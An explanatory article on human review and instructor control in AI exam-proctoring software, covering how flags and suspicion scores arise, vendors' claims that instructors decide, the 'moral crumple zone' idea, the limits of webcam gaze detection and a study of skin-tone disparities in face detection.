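# Human review and instructor control in exam-flagging software

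## What is a flag, and what happens between a flag and a penalty?

In online exam proctoring, students take an exam on their own computers, usually at home, and are supervised through a webcam, a microphone and software on the computer. Much of this software contains detectors, each of which looks for one kind of event, such as a second face in the picture, a voice in the room or a student turning away from the screen. When the event occurs, or appears to, the software adds a time-stamped mark, called a flag, to the recording. Human proctors who watch an exam also add flags.

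A flag is much weaker than an accusation. The University of Iowa's *What is a Flag?*, a guide for pharmacy students, defines it as an incident in which the AI detects "potential behaviors of concern" from eye movements, body movements, sounds and objects in view. Respondus, which sells Respondus Monitor, tells instructors that flags aren't cheating, and its list of flags includes a dropped internet connection, bad lighting and an unplugged webcam. Under the *Flag System* of Examity, another proctoring company, a session gets a yellow flag if a young child is present, even when the child clearly gave the test-taker no help.

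A student is taking a calculus exam at home, and her instructor allows scratch paper. She looks down to work out an integral, writes for a minute, then looks up and enters her answer. If the software flags her, that is a false flag, meaning a flag on a session in which the student broke no rules. Several people could stop her case before it reaches a penalty, but at some points nobody would look at it.

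### Live, automated and mixed proctoring

In live proctoring, a person watches while the student works. That person may be the instructor or an employee of the vendor, the company that supplies the service. At the University of Connecticut, instructors can watch their own class over video conferencing or use ProctorU, an outside service, according to UConn's *Proctoring Options* (2024). A live proctor can speak to the student and settle a doubt on the spot, for example by asking the calculus student to hold her sheet up to the camera.

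In automated proctoring, software records the session and marks events without anyone watching live. What happens next varies. *A Visual Analytics Approach to Facilitate the Proctoring of Online Exams* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) calls a system fully automated when the software itself classifies behaviour as cheating or not cheating, and semi-automated when people check what the software has picked out.

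Few vendors openly advertise full automation. Heinrich (2025), in *A Systematic-Narrative Review of Online Proctoring Systems*, examined vendors' websites for 33 systems but could not test the products. Of the 24 systems described in enough detail to analyse, 21 had some form of automated flag. Three (HirePro, Iris Invigilation and Proctorstone) had some form of automated decision, in which software alone bars a student from the exam, substantially interrupts it or ends it early. Most of the websites were vague about how much the software does unsupervised, so more than three systems may automate decisions.

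In the mixed form, human review happens at different stages. University College Dublin (UCD) ran a pilot from 2020 to 2022, and its *eProctoring guidance* describes two versions that both rely on recordings. In "record only", the vendor sends the institution everything, with AI highlighting potential breaches to varying extents. In "record and review", the vendor's staff review the recordings first and send clips or stills with comments. UCD warns that AI without a human reviewer can return a very large number of false flags to the institution. Honorlock, another vendor, involves people during the exam. Central Connecticut State University tells its nursing students that the software alerts a live proctor when it detects suspected dishonesty.

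A system can allow human review without guaranteeing it. Oregon State Ecampus' *Exploring technology as an online exam proctoring solution* describes automated proctoring as a process in which the instructor "may" review the recording after the software has filtered it. An instructor may therefore review one student's session but not another's, even under identical settings.

### Why institutions adopted it, and who uses it now

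Heinrich dates computer-based proctoring to the early 2000s, well before the pandemic. Coghlan, Miller and Paterson (2020), in *Good Proctor or "Big Brother"?*, list the attractions: students who live far away or have limited mobility can sit exams, parents can sit them at night, and the institution saves on exam centres and professional invigilators. Live remote proctors reduce that saving. Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues (2024), in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement*, point out that online exams offer more chances to cheat and so need more proctors per student than exams in a hall. Software was expected to take over most of the watching.

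Then Covid-19 closed exam halls. Coghlan and colleagues cite a 2020 poll in which 54 per cent of educational institutions were using online proctoring. That figure reflects lockdown conditions, so it is not a reliable estimate for 2026.

Current use is hard to measure, as Heinrich found when trying to gauge it from the clients that vendors name on their websites. Some large public systems are still buying. Honorlock's *What is Cluely & How to Block It*, a company statement online by September 2025, reports statewide selections by the Alabama Community College System and the Foundation for California Community Colleges. Other institutions have cut back. Heinrich's university, Massey in New Zealand, suspended online proctoring for a year to evaluate it, and UCD has had no centrally supported tool since its pilot ended. In August 2026, the trade press article *Exam Integrity Under Growing Pressure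 as AI Changes Cheating Risks* (FE News) reported that the accountancy body ACCA had announced the withdrawal of its remotely invigilated exams over security concerns.

### Three human roles

People enter the process in three capacities. Somebody chooses the settings, somebody reviews the evidence, and somebody decides the outcome. (Proctorio's *Where Machines Assist, Humans Decide*, a vendor's account of its own product, assigns all three to the customer.)

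One instructor can end up with most of this work. According to Florida State University's *Honorlock Video Proctoring Guide* (2021), the university's testing center stopped evaluating recordings for academic dishonesty in summer 2021, and instructors who kept using Honorlock had to review them themselves. Iowa's pharmacy college divides the work among a trained proctor, an assessment manager, two associate deans and an Honor Council. An instructor can influence the flags by choosing the settings without reviewing any recordings, and a dean who decides a case may never have seen those settings.

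### Settings and recording

The institution first buys the product and sets conditions on its use. Under Texas A&M University-Commerce's *Considerations for Using Online Proctoring Service*, for example, a dean must approve each instructor who wants to use Proctorio, and the instructor must take training before the software is activated in a course.

The instructor then configures each exam. Capture settings control what the software records, such as webcam, microphone or screen, and other settings control how much the recorded behaviour counts afterwards. Proctorio locks the capture settings once students have begun. Oregon State Ecampus' *Proctorio Gradebook Guidance* explains that this keeps exam conditions the same for all students.

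Instructors can prevent some false flags over scratch paper by choosing a suitable sensitivity level before the exam. Respondus offers three. "Standard", the default, suits students who mostly look towards their screen. "Relaxed" relies less on finding a face and more on whether a person is in the frame, and Respondus recommends it for exams in which students write on paper. "Strict" adds a flag for a partly hidden face, and Grand Valley State University's *Sensitivity Levels for Respondus Monitor Proctoring Results* reserves it for tests without books, calculators or scratch paper. A help page from another vendor, SmarterProctoring's *What flags are detected*, makes a similar distinction between "No Face" and "No Person", and notes that exams with scratch paper often use "No Person". An instructor who allows paper but keeps the default makes a false flag more likely, perhaps without knowing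 there was a choice.

The meaning of a glance also depends on the exam rules. The National Association of Parliamentarians' *ExamSoft Integrity Guidelines* (2023) forbid candidates to write on scratch paper and warn them that the AI will flag them for looking away from the screen. The calculus student's movement would be evidence of a breach under those rules, but it is ordinary work in her own exam.

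### Detectors and flags

During the exam, the vendor's software runs on its own. Some products include a look-away detector, often called eye tracking, which infers from head position, eye position or both that the student is not facing the screen. Others detect only that a face has disappeared. The calculus student could set off either kind. When her head drops, the software loses her face and a flag such as "Missing from Frame" appears on the timeline. The help article *Understanding automated proctoring annotations* calls the loss of a face "often innocent" and gives looking down to write with a permitted item as a common reason.

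Vendors and students can count errors differently. Respondus uses "false positive" for a flag that marks a student as missing when her face is clearly visible. By that standard, the calculus student's flag is correct because her face did leave the picture. But she broke no rule, so it is still a false flag, and a more accurate face detector would also flag her.

If a live proctor is also watching, they can dismiss the glance or escalate it. Austin Peay State University's *AI Requests & Flags* rates "frequently looking to the side" as high risk in live proctoring, the same level as leaving the testing area. A student with her paper beside the keyboard will often look to the side, and the proctor's response depends largely on whether anyone has told them that this exam allows paper.

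The student can also take some steps herself, such as angling the webcam so that her face stays in view when she writes. At Iowa she can file an incident report after an interruption such as a ringing phone, which the college will consider in any later review. But to report a glance at permitted paper, she would first have to guess that the software had flagged it.

### Score, ranking and review

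After the exam, the software combines each session's flags into a suspicion score, a number used to rank sessions for review. Respondus calls its version Review Priority and displays it as Low, Medium or High. A detector's weight is how much its output counts toward the score.

For example, if each look-away flag had a weight of 2 and each second-face flag a weight of 10, nine flagged glances at scratch paper would score 18, and a session in which another person appeared once would score 10. The innocent student would rank higher than the one with a second person in the room. Real formulas are more complicated (Respondus refers to "weights and other adjustments"), but any score that adds up flags can give a high rank to a student with a frequent, harmless habit.

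The instructor can still intervene without watching any video. Oregon State tells instructors who see too many flags in a class to lower the weight of the behaviour causing them, and Proctorio then recalculates every score. In the invented example, setting the look-away weight to zero lowers the calculus student's score from 18 to 0.

Cal State Fullerton's material for instructors shows that Proctorio then ranks students from the highest suspicion score to the lowest, in colours from red to green. The ranking is meant to save instructors time. The teachers whom Li and colleagues interviewed thought it almost impossible to review every video, and one described exams of two to three hours with hundreds of students. For example, 200 students taking a two-and-a-half-hour exam would produce 500 hours of recordings.

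So instructors review only a sample of flagged sessions, and the guidance they receive encourages this. Oregon State says they should need to review only a few brief snippets for select students. Honorlock's *How to Interpret Flags* advises those short of time to concentrate on sessions with "high and violation flags". The training at Texas A&M University-Commerce covers how many flags justify opening a recording. The review rate is the share of flagged sessions that a person examines. If 60 of the 200 students have flags and the instructor opens 15 of their recordings, the rate is 25 per cent. Bulut and colleagues cite one proctoring company's finding of a rate around 10 per cent.

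If the calculus student is in the middle of the list, probably nobody will open her recording, and in most cases that does her no harm. The flag stays on file until the institution or vendor deletes the recording, which at Iowa happens within a year unless it is needed for a misconduct case. A high score that nobody checks is more dangerous. Respondus displays its rating on the class roster, so an instructor can see "High" beside a name, skip the video and confront the student anyway. If her exam used one of the few systems that make automated decisions, the software might already have ended it.

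A reviewer who does open the clip sees a student look down, write and look up. The webcam may not show the desk, so the clip alone may not prove that the sheet was innocent. Under UCD's guidance the case would still end here, because repeated looks towards one place are not evidence and a recording must clearly show the breach, such as a phone in use. An instructor will also remember having allowed paper, but a vendor's reviewer will know this only if someone has passed it on.

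At Iowa, the assessment manager reviews whatever the first proctor reports, which gives the student a second chance of having a misreading caught. At the University of Pittsburgh, only the course's own faculty can view Proctorio recordings, according to the university's *Proctorio Support Guide (Instructor)*. Anyone outside the course is therefore unlikely to question a misreading there before a formal complaint is made.

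### From referral to appeal

A reviewer who remains suspicious refers the case, and the student usually gets her first chance to explain around then. Florida State tells the instructor to meet with the student, ideally over Zoom, and go through the relevant excerpts on a shared screen. She can point out, for example, that the exam instructions allowed scratch paper. The instructor should go further only if a violation still seems more likely than not, which is the "preponderance of evidence" standard.

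Universities differ on how instructors should conduct that conversation. UNC's *Reviewing & Reporting Alleged Violations* encourages instructors to raise their concerns with the student, but it requires them to tell her that she need not respond and forbids questions that could lead her to incriminate herself. An innocent student who therefore stays silent may lose an early chance to clear up a misunderstanding.

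If the instructor persists, Florida State gives the student at least five class days to choose whether to accept an agreement, contest only the sanction or go to a hearing. At Iowa, the assessment manager sends a credible concern to the associate deans for the Honor Council to consider. The result may be a misconduct finding, the institution's formal conclusion that the student broke the rules. Penalties follow from the finding. At Central Connecticut, they range from a zero on the assignment to a failed course, suspension or expulsion.

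The student can then appeal, and Central Connecticut provides an appeal form. Iowa may archive the video in the official record of a misconduct case, so the people hearing an appeal could watch the same minute of a student writing on paper that a first reviewer might have cleared.

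## Who decides whether a flag means misconduct?

Vendors generally say that their software flags events and that someone at the institution decides whether the student cheated. The products differ in how much happens before that person reviews the events, and in whether an outside proctor reviews them first.

Respondus Monitor has the fewest steps between a flag and a decision. Kent State, which dropped Proctorio in 2025 and now uses Respondus Monitor, says the service has no live proctors. An algorithm reports irregularities and the instructor interprets them. Respondus gives its Review Priority rating no more authority than a flag. Even its live option relies on the customer's staff. Baylor University's *Instructor Live Proctoring* (2021) describes the instructor watching students by video conference.

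Verificient, the company behind Proctortrack, also denies that its software decides whether a student has cheated. But it writes that the algorithms "decide which behaviors are abnormal" and highlight them for professors. Its default exam terms forbid calculations on paper unless the test instructions explicitly allow them, so an instructor who keeps those terms is partly enforcing the company's rules.

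ExamSoft's product specification describes ExamMonitor H.R., a version that combines AI analysis with human proctors and is sold in units of 90 minutes of recording. According to ExamSoft's *Proctoring Process for Exam-Takers*, the AI marks the recording first, then a professional proctor separately reviews and marks it before the institution receives the file with its marked timeline. Gaconnier says in *Clearing Up Confusion* that the company leaves the final decision to the customer because exam administrators set the rules and know each exam-taker's circumstances. The calculus student's scratch paper illustrates why that is a good reason.

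The institution then enters its decision in ExamSoft's portal. ExamSoft's *Tips for A.I.-Assisted Exam Integrity Reviews* reserves the status "Confirmed Breach" for cases where someone at the institution has reviewed both the AI report and the recording. An institution can have a junior reviewer make a recommendation and a senior colleague choose the final status.

Proctorio's employees watch the exam or its recording in three of its paid services. In Live Proctoring, an employee watches the whole exam. In Live Pop-In, the software alerts an employee, who can enter the session and intervene. In Professional Review, employees review the recordings afterwards and pick out what the customer should look at first, but the customer still receives every recording. In January 2021, Proctorio (2021) reported that only a small percentage of customers used each service, so at most institutions the first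 person to look at a flag worked for the institution.

Honorlock's proctors can also enter an exam. The University of Missouri System's *Defining Honorlock in-exam flags for students* (2024) tells students that the instructor or exam administrator judges whether they were dishonest. But a proctor's mark can sound like a judgement. Ohio State's *Viewing Honorlock Results* explains that "violations" come from Honorlock's live proctors. The University of Arkansas tells instructors that a session with one or more violations appears in the summary report as a "Critical Session", so an instructor who opens the report sees a vendor employee's conclusion before seeing the student.

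### Proctorio's argument to the senators

Six US senators asked Proctorio what it had done to make its monitoring accurate for all students, regardless of religious dress, skin tone, gender or hairstyle. Mike Olsen, the company's founder and chief executive, answered on 7 January 2021. He first said that the software supplies recordings and marks points in them, and that exam administrators have "the ability and obligation" to analyse that material independently and determine whether anyone broke the rules. Proctorio argued that since the software makes no determinations about misconduct, it cannot make inaccurate ones.

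The conclusion follows from the premises, but the senators had asked a broader question, which was whether the monitoring was accurate. If the software marks a student as absent while she is in plain view, it has made an error, no matter who decides what to do about the flag. Elsewhere in the letter, Proctorio acknowledged that face detection and look-away detection may not work if something covers much of the face. It had also hired BABL AI, an ethics consultancy, to advise on and audit a new version of its face-detection algorithms.

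The premise that the software only marks events is also weaker than it looks, because the vendor controls how the software recognises them. Proctorio now writes on its website that the software "simply follows the rules set by the administrator or institution". The suspicion level is zero by default, so nobody stands out until an administrator changes the settings. An administrator can decide that looking away matters in a particular exam, but Proctorio's detector determines whether a particular turn of the head counts as looking away.

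Proctorio called independent analysis an obligation, but its letter described nothing that would stop an instructor from acting on a score alone. When instructors do review sessions, the software has usually influenced which ones they look at. The University of Michigan's *Respondus Monitor Review Procedure*, for nursing exams, requires staff to check students with a High Review Priority. If an instructor chooses to review every session, Honorlock's training quiz, *Reviewing Proctored Exams*, says that this would take too long and tells them to try again and focus on the sessions that Honorlock highlights.

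An instructor may therefore never open the recording of a student who cheats without setting off a detector. An instructor who opens a high-ranked recording has already seen a red bar or the word "High" beside the student's name. Examity recommends that an instructor review its red flags immediately, but in the same passage it gives them the heading "Cheating Detected", which, if correct, would leave the instructor little to decide.

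Proctorio replies that customers control the ranking and can check it. They set the weights for each exam and hold the full recordings, so they can open a low-ranked session or reject a high-ranked one. Proctorio contrasted this "human-reviewable evidence" with decisions based on "opaque algorithms". Respondus users also have some control. At Grand Valley State University, instructors can change the sensitivity level after the exam. This immediately updates the scores and rankings, so a student can move up or down the list without any change to her recording.

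These controls make it possible to correct a bad flag, but changing the weights helps only if the instructor knows they need changing, and a recording helps only if someone opens it. To choose a sensible weight, an instructor would need to know in advance how often a detector is wrong, and neither control provides that information.

### Decisions made before the instructor is involved

Proctorio can require a face check before students see any exam questions. If a student fails it three times, a chat with the company's support staff opens automatically. The support agent can request webcam images, suggest a change of lighting or position, or override the software and let the student in. According to Proctorio, the average wait for this help in 2020 was about 12.4 seconds.

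The letter described one such case from 2020, in which a customer reported that the software was not recognising a darker-skinned test-taker as present. Proctorio's staff repeated the check with the student in the same room, on the same computer and webcam. The student failed the first attempt, then passed the second after moving back from the camera on the support lead's advice. Proctorio knew of fewer than five complaints that suggested a problem due to race, and it attributed all of them to lighting or to the webcam's position or quality.

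A detector could fail darker-skinned students more often even if most of them eventually get through by moving or adding a lamp. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cites a software researcher's finding that the face-detection model Proctorio was using failed to recognise Black faces more than half the time. Complaints are a poor measure of how often this happens, because a student who gets into the exam after a few anxious minutes may never report the problem.

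None of this is a finding of misconduct, so it doesn't contradict the literal claim in Proctorio's letter. But Proctorio does more than mark recordings for someone else to interpret. Its software can hold up a student's exam, and a Proctorio employee can then decide, without asking the instructor, whether to override the software. In another paid service, Live ID Verification, a Proctorio employee compares the student's face with a photo ID, and a student who doesn't pass can't reach the exam.

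Software can also act during an exam on an instruction that the customer gave beforehand. Proctorio writes that it will not remove a student who leaves the camera's view unless the administrator has set it up that way. With that setting on, a person has chosen the rule, but nobody has considered why this particular student moved. (Whether the law would treat her removal as a human decision is a separate question.)

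### The charge of blame-shifting

EFF read the replies that Proctorio, ProctorU and ExamSoft sent to the senators and accused all three of shifting blame. It argued that the companies advertise automatic detection to sell their products, but respond to complaints about false flags by saying that educators make all the final decisions. EFF quotes ProctorU's claim to offer "fully automated online proctoring" and ExamSoft's promise that "Advanced A.I. software" would detect abnormal behaviour.

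Those statements are compatible, because a detector can be good at finding events worth checking while a person makes the decision. The harder problem is that the vendors also market their products as saving instructors time. ExamSoft's *Strengthen Exam Integrity with Digital Monitoring* promises the institution "the final review" and a service that requires far less time and effort from educators. Proctorio says its Professional Review reduces the customer's review time. Some of this saving is harmless, because nobody needs to watch hours of a student typing. But the companies' defence against false flags depends on instructors taking the time to review the flagged parts, and a customer who bought the product to save time has a reason to skip them.

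EFF concluded that instructors had been punishing students on automated results alone, "perhaps the majority of the time". Its main evidence came from ProctorU, which said when it announced the end of its AI-only service that about 10 per cent of faculty members reviewed the video of flagged students. That figure doesn't establish EFF's conclusion, because an instructor who ignores the video may also ignore the flag, and then the student isn't penalised. EFF would also need to know how many unreviewed flags led to an accusation. The figure still weakens the defence, offered by some vendors, that instructors check the evidence.

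EFF does not think more vendor staff would solve the problem, because teachers might trust a company's reviewers more than its software and so check even less themselves. EFF asks each company to publish how many videos people at the company or the school review, and how many flags they dismiss at each stage. Those figures would show whether the instructor's decision is a real check or mostly a formality.

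### Is the instructor a "moral crumple zone"?

According to the vendors, an instructor who wrongly accuses a student is responsible for the mistake. Whether that is fair depends on how much control the instructor had. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how blame for a failure in an automated system can fall on a person who had limited control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame in a similar way, which protects the technology's reputation.

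One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators relied on another reading, which misled them into thinking too much water was flowing, and they shut off the emergency pumps. News reports focused on human error, although managers had ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters and the designers had left the operators without the information they needed.

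Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot could no longer work as designed, and control passed to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. They raised the nose when they needed to lower it, and the plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. Elish explains that under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so officially only the pilots could have failed.

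Proctorio's argument to the senators similarly assigns responsibility based only on who makes the final decision. If the software by definition determines nothing, then the instructor is responsible for every wrong determination, however misleading the flags were, and the detector is never at fault.

But an instructor has far more control than those pilots did, and doesn't have to judge a flag within four minutes. The instructor can replay the recording, lower a weight, ask the student what she was doing or drop the matter. An instructor who reports a student because of a red bar, without opening a video that is a click away, has made an avoidable mistake and deserves much of the blame. Elish gives the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, as an example of an automated system that did not create a moral crumple zone. The technicians could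 learn of the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain, and months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time the accidents became public.

Her comparison of these cases depends partly on what the operators knew and what they had the authority to do. By that test, the label "moral crumple zone" fits some instructors better than others. Suppose a department requires the software, nobody has explained the sensitivity levels, and the instructor has 500 hours of recordings and a week to submit grades. The settings are available, but they give this instructor little practical control. The label would be an excuse for an experienced user who chose the product, knows the weights and has 20 students.

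The comparison has limits. Elish studied public perceptions of blame after well-known accidents, and none of her cases involves teaching. A misconduct case is usually confidential, so there may be no public argument about who was at fault. The mistake also harms the student before anyone blames the instructor, and the student has less control than either the instructor or the vendor. She can't set the weights, and according to ExamSoft's *Exam Integrity*, she can't see the results in ExamMonitor.

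### The institution's part at Ohio State

Vendors often say that the instructor decides whether a flag means misconduct, and some universities say the same. Austin Peay State University's *Honorlock Exam Results* tells instructors that it is "ultimately up to you" to decide whether misconduct occurred. Ohio State also uses Honorlock, but a committee makes the formal decision.

Instructors at Ohio State must report suspected misconduct to the Committee on Academic Misconduct. Under Ohio State's *Faculty Obligations*, a panel of at least four committee members, including at least two faculty members and a student, hears from the instructor and the accused student. It then decides whether a violation is more likely than not and authorises any grade penalty. The accused student may appeal on limited grounds, including that the evidence did not support the panel's findings of fact.

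Ohio State's committee does not use Honorlock's AI-generated flags as evidence of cheating. According to the university's *Getting Started with Honorlock for Instructors*, the committee evaluates a case under the Code of Student Conduct and the stated rules of the course and exam. A referral may include Honorlock recordings and records. The university also warns instructors that neither the number of flags nor their ranking shows that misconduct occurred, because a siren outside, a loud noise downstairs or a reflection in a mirror could set one off.

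If the calculus student's instructor reported her there, a list of nine look-away flags would not count against her. The instructor would need other evidence, such as forbidden notes visible in the recording. This makes it much harder for a detector's error to lead to a misconduct finding. The university does not define "records" in that guidance, so it is unclear whether the word covers a session log that lists the same events without calling them flags.

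The rule applies only once a case reaches the committee, and by then a flag may already have led the instructor to open this student's recording and not someone else's. Ohio State addresses that earlier stage by strongly recommending that instructors watch every student's entire recording. This is the opposite of what Honorlock's training quiz teaches. Following it would remove most of the ranking's influence, though many instructors probably can't. Honorlock's player runs at up to 20 times normal speed, which would cut 500 hours of recordings to 25, but nobody could follow a whispered conversation at that speed.

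Honorlock's dashboard shows the share of sessions that someone has reviewed, so a lack of review can be visible. That share may overstate how much review took place, though. A green tick appears as soon as an instructor opens a student's results, and the instructor can also change it by hand. If the share counts those ticks, it can include sessions that someone opened but did not watch.

Not every student who faces an allegation goes before a panel. A student who admits the violation can waive the hearing, and a single committee member then sets the penalty. She can appeal only on the ground that the penalty is grossly disproportionate. An innocent student who admitted a violation to end the matter quickly would therefore give up the chance to have a panel examine the recording. If a student goes to a hearing and the panel clears her, the committee destroys the case records after a year but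 keeps her name on a permanent list of students found not in violation.

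## How much does an eye-movement flag reveal?

Ohio State's committee does not accept flags as evidence of cheating, and look-away flags show why that is sensible. The software estimates where a student is looking using an ordinary webcam, and students look away for many reasons other than cheating.

### How webcam software estimates where someone is looking

The software analyses individual frames of the video. It starts with face detection, which determines whether a picture contains a face and, if so, where. Face recognition goes further and compares two faces to check whether they belong to the same person. Klum and Smetters explain in a Respondus paper, *Algorithm Fairness and Respondus Monitor Proctoring*, that older face detectors often rely on differences in brightness between parts of the face. Newer ones use neural networks.

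Once the software has found a face, it can estimate head pose, the direction the head is pointing. A common method locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the chin, then uses their positions in the image to calculate how far the head has turned. This requires no information about the pupils. If a student keeps her head still and glances sideways, her head pose doesn't change.

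Gaze estimation also takes the eyes into account. Some software measures where the iris sits between the corners of the eye and combines this with head pose. Other software uses a model that predicts gaze direction from the picture. In *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams*, Shih, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe a model that predicts a gaze angle for each frame of a recording. They built it for the Duolingo English Test, which people take at home and human proctors review afterwards.

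The software treats a student as looking away when the angle exceeds a set threshold. It usually requires a minimum duration as well, because otherwise every flicker of the eyes could produce a flag. For example, a detector might raise a flag whenever the angle stays above 18 degrees for three seconds.

An angle doesn't show what the student is looking at, though. Suppose her laptop screen is 30 centimetres wide and she sits 60 centimetres from its centre. She has to look about 14 degrees to the side to read something at the edge. If she leans in to 40 centimetres, the angle grows to about 21 degrees, and the detector with the 18-degree threshold could flag her for reading the exam.

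Calibration reduces this problem. *Analyzing Anti-Cheating Gaze-Tracking Programs* (Bukvic and Zhao, 2023) describes E-Proctor, a browser plugin that makes students look at nine points on the screen before the exam so that it can match their eye positions to screen locations. The calibration becomes less reliable if the student later shifts in her chair or tilts the laptop.

The Duolingo system had no such calibration, and Shih and colleagues warn against using its gaze readings alone to decide that someone is looking away. They expected software that only applies a threshold to perform poorly, partly because it judges each frame separately while a human proctor can consider the whole session. They had not yet tested this.

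### What the named products measure

Several well-known products may not track eyes, although people often call what they do eye tracking. Proctorio's own descriptions of its software differ. In a February settings guide for exam administrators, Proctorio (2021) wrote that the software analyses video for "head & eye movements". In a letter to the senators a month earlier, it listed head movement among the events that the software marks in video, but not eye movement. Proctorio also referred in that letter to "gaze detection" and to algorithms that determine which direction a face is looking.

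The settings guide is not technically precise. It also calls the feature "facial-recognition", although the company had told the senators that it does not use algorithms to identify individual faces. A help page from YouTestMe, an exam platform that works with Proctorio, is clearer. *How to Disable AI-Based Features in Proctorio Live Session* lists "Looking Away / Out of Frame" as the Head Movement metric. Proctorio's flag therefore probably depends mainly on which way the face is pointing, but these documents don't rule out some use of eye position.

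Respondus Monitor's published list of flags has none for looking away, but Respondus says the list is not comprehensive. A student who turns far enough from the webcam can still trigger the "Missing from Frame" flag. The University of Iowa's definition of a flag, which covers ExamMonitor, mentions eye movements but not how the software measures them.

A detector that measures only head movement would miss a student who moves just her eyes to read a note stuck to the edge of her screen, and it could flag a student who is only stretching her neck. An instructor would need to ask the vendor what the software measured before treating "looking away" as a fact about a student's eyes.

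### From a movement to a broken rule

An instructor who treats a look-away flag as evidence of cheating assumes that the student's eyes or head moved, that she was looking at something to get information from it, and that the rules forbade her to use it. The detector gives direct evidence only of the movement.

The calculus student moved her eyes to read scratch paper, which her instructor had allowed. Another student might move her eyes to stare at a blank wall while trying to remember a formula. A student copying from a hidden textbook could make exactly the same eye movement as either of them.

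A recording can sometimes show what the flag doesn't, for instance if a textbook is visible. A room scan helps less, because it shows only what was there when the student made it.

### Fair's investigation

C. Christine Fair, a professor at Georgetown University, investigated a cheating case for the university's honor council during the pandemic, which she describes in *The Problems of Panoptic Invigilation Programs as Evidence of Cheating* (Fair, 2023). An instructor had accused a student in a health programme of cheating on numerous online quizzes. The only evidence was video of the student looking away from the screen.

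Fair watched hours of footage from about a dozen quizzes. After the student had scanned the room for each quiz, the footage showed her from mid-torso up. In most of the quizzes she often looked away, frequently up and to her right.

Fair writes that Panopto, which she calls a popular proctoring program, flagged the eye movements. Panopto is better known as a system for recording and sharing lectures, so her description of its role may be inaccurate. The evidence against the student would have been just as weak if Panopto had only recorded the quizzes and the instructor had picked out the glances.

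When Fair objected that people naturally look away while thinking, the instructor produced more data. The student had looked away most on the quizzes where she scored lowest, and she had spent the most time on the questions where she looked away. She had also run out of time. The instructor concluded that the student had been trying to find answers she did not know. Fair said these were the hardest questions and the student was struggling to remember the material.

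The instructor's data fit both explanations. A student will look away more and take longer on hard questions whether searching for an answer or trying to recall one. The low scores fit Fair's explanation slightly better, since successful cheating should have raised them, but the student could also have searched and found nothing.

Fair does not report how the case ended, and she gives only one investigator's account of one dispute. But her account shows that an instructor can build an accusation on eye movements alone. She argues that universities should require other evidence before they find a student guilty, and should clear students who were found guilty only because they looked away.

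### Looking away while thinking

Fair supports her argument with decades of psychological research. She reports that Benedek and colleagues (2017) found strong evidence that looking away, or briefly closing the eyes, reduces mental load during demanding work such as mental arithmetic. Doing so shuts out visual information that might interfere with a person's thoughts. Fair also cites two studies, from 2007 and 2010, in which people moved their eyes about twice as often when retrieving something from long-term memory as in tasks that didn't require this.

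Exams require these kinds of mental work. A closed-book exam in particular asks students to recall information, so an honest student has reason to look away many times. Shih and colleagues, whose employer runs a proctored exam, acknowledge that test-takers may look at arbitrary places as they think.

The research does not show how often a particular detector will flag such students. Much of it took place in laboratories. One study that Fair cites examined people looking away from an experimenter's face, and she notes that it did not test people in front of a computer screen. Many of the eye movements in such studies may also be too small or brief to trigger a detector, and a head-movement detector would miss any made with the eyes alone.

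Fair also suggests that look-away flags may affect some groups more than others. She cites a study in which women and men differed in their eye movements during a mental rotation test, although eye movements varied as much among women as between women and men. She also cites differences between European American and Chinese students in how they looked at pictures, but concedes that the relevance to proctoring is far from obvious. These findings are reasons to test detectors for unequal error rates, but they do not show that such rates exist.

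### Glasses, lighting and disability

Other false flags arise because the software has no clear view of the student's face. Respondus attributes poor face detection to highly reflective glasses, baseball caps, hands on the face, very low lighting and light from behind. Reflections can also hide the pupils from software that estimates gaze. Proctorio told the senators that masks or religious clothing may make gaze detection less sensitive.

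Better lighting doesn't always help. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* describes how Areeb Khan, a law student, tried to sign in for a practice bar exam in 2020. ExamSoft's program, Examplify, reported that poor lighting prevented it from identifying his face. He added light and even tried his bathroom, the brightest room in his apartment, but neither worked. He suspected that his dark skin was the cause. His case shows how a camera system can fail, but because it involved an identity check, it isn't evidence of how often look-away detectors fail.

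Some eye conditions could plausibly confuse a detector even in perfect light. Nystagmus causes involuntary eye movements, and some people who have it turn their heads to see more steadily. In people with strabismus, the two eyes point in different directions, so a gaze model may not reliably identify which one to follow. A student with low vision may sit unusually close to the screen, which changes the angles as described above.

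There is little evidence about how often this happens, and none of the sources cited here gives an error rate. Proctorio wrote that it had not identified any instance in which a disability or muscle condition affected accuracy, but that is weak reassurance without a test designed to find such errors. At the time, the company was asking two consultancies to identify settings that might falsely flag students. Fair argues that neurodivergent students may find it hard to keep their eyes on a screen, and that students with some physical conditions may be unable to sit still for long. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Calls For Virtual Exam Software Companies to Improve Equity* refers to reports that students with disabilities had severe problems with the software, including lockouts and false accusations.

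### Flags by skin tone and sex

Researchers have measured unequal flagging more carefully for skin tone, although they studied face detection, not gaze. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues, 2022) examined Respondus Monitor's output for 357 students at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020, using one exam from each of four large science courses.

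One researcher classified each student's skin tone from a high-resolution photograph on a six-point scale. A second researcher did the same for 40 of the photographs. The two chose the same category only 47 per cent of the time but were within one category of each other 97.5 per cent of the time, so the team merged the six categories into three groups. The results below are averages per student.

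| Skin-tone group | Students | Flags of all kinds | "Missing from Frame" flags | Share of exam with face detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | 41 | 6.07 | 4.79 | 78% |
| Medium | 187 | 1.91 | 1.39 | 87% |
| Lighter | 129 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 92% |

Students with darker skin were also significantly more likely to receive a Medium or High Review Priority. Men and women did not differ significantly in total flags or priority ratings, though the software detected men's faces slightly less often. Women with darker skin were 5.6 times more likely to be flagged than women with lighter skin, but only 24 women were in the darker group.

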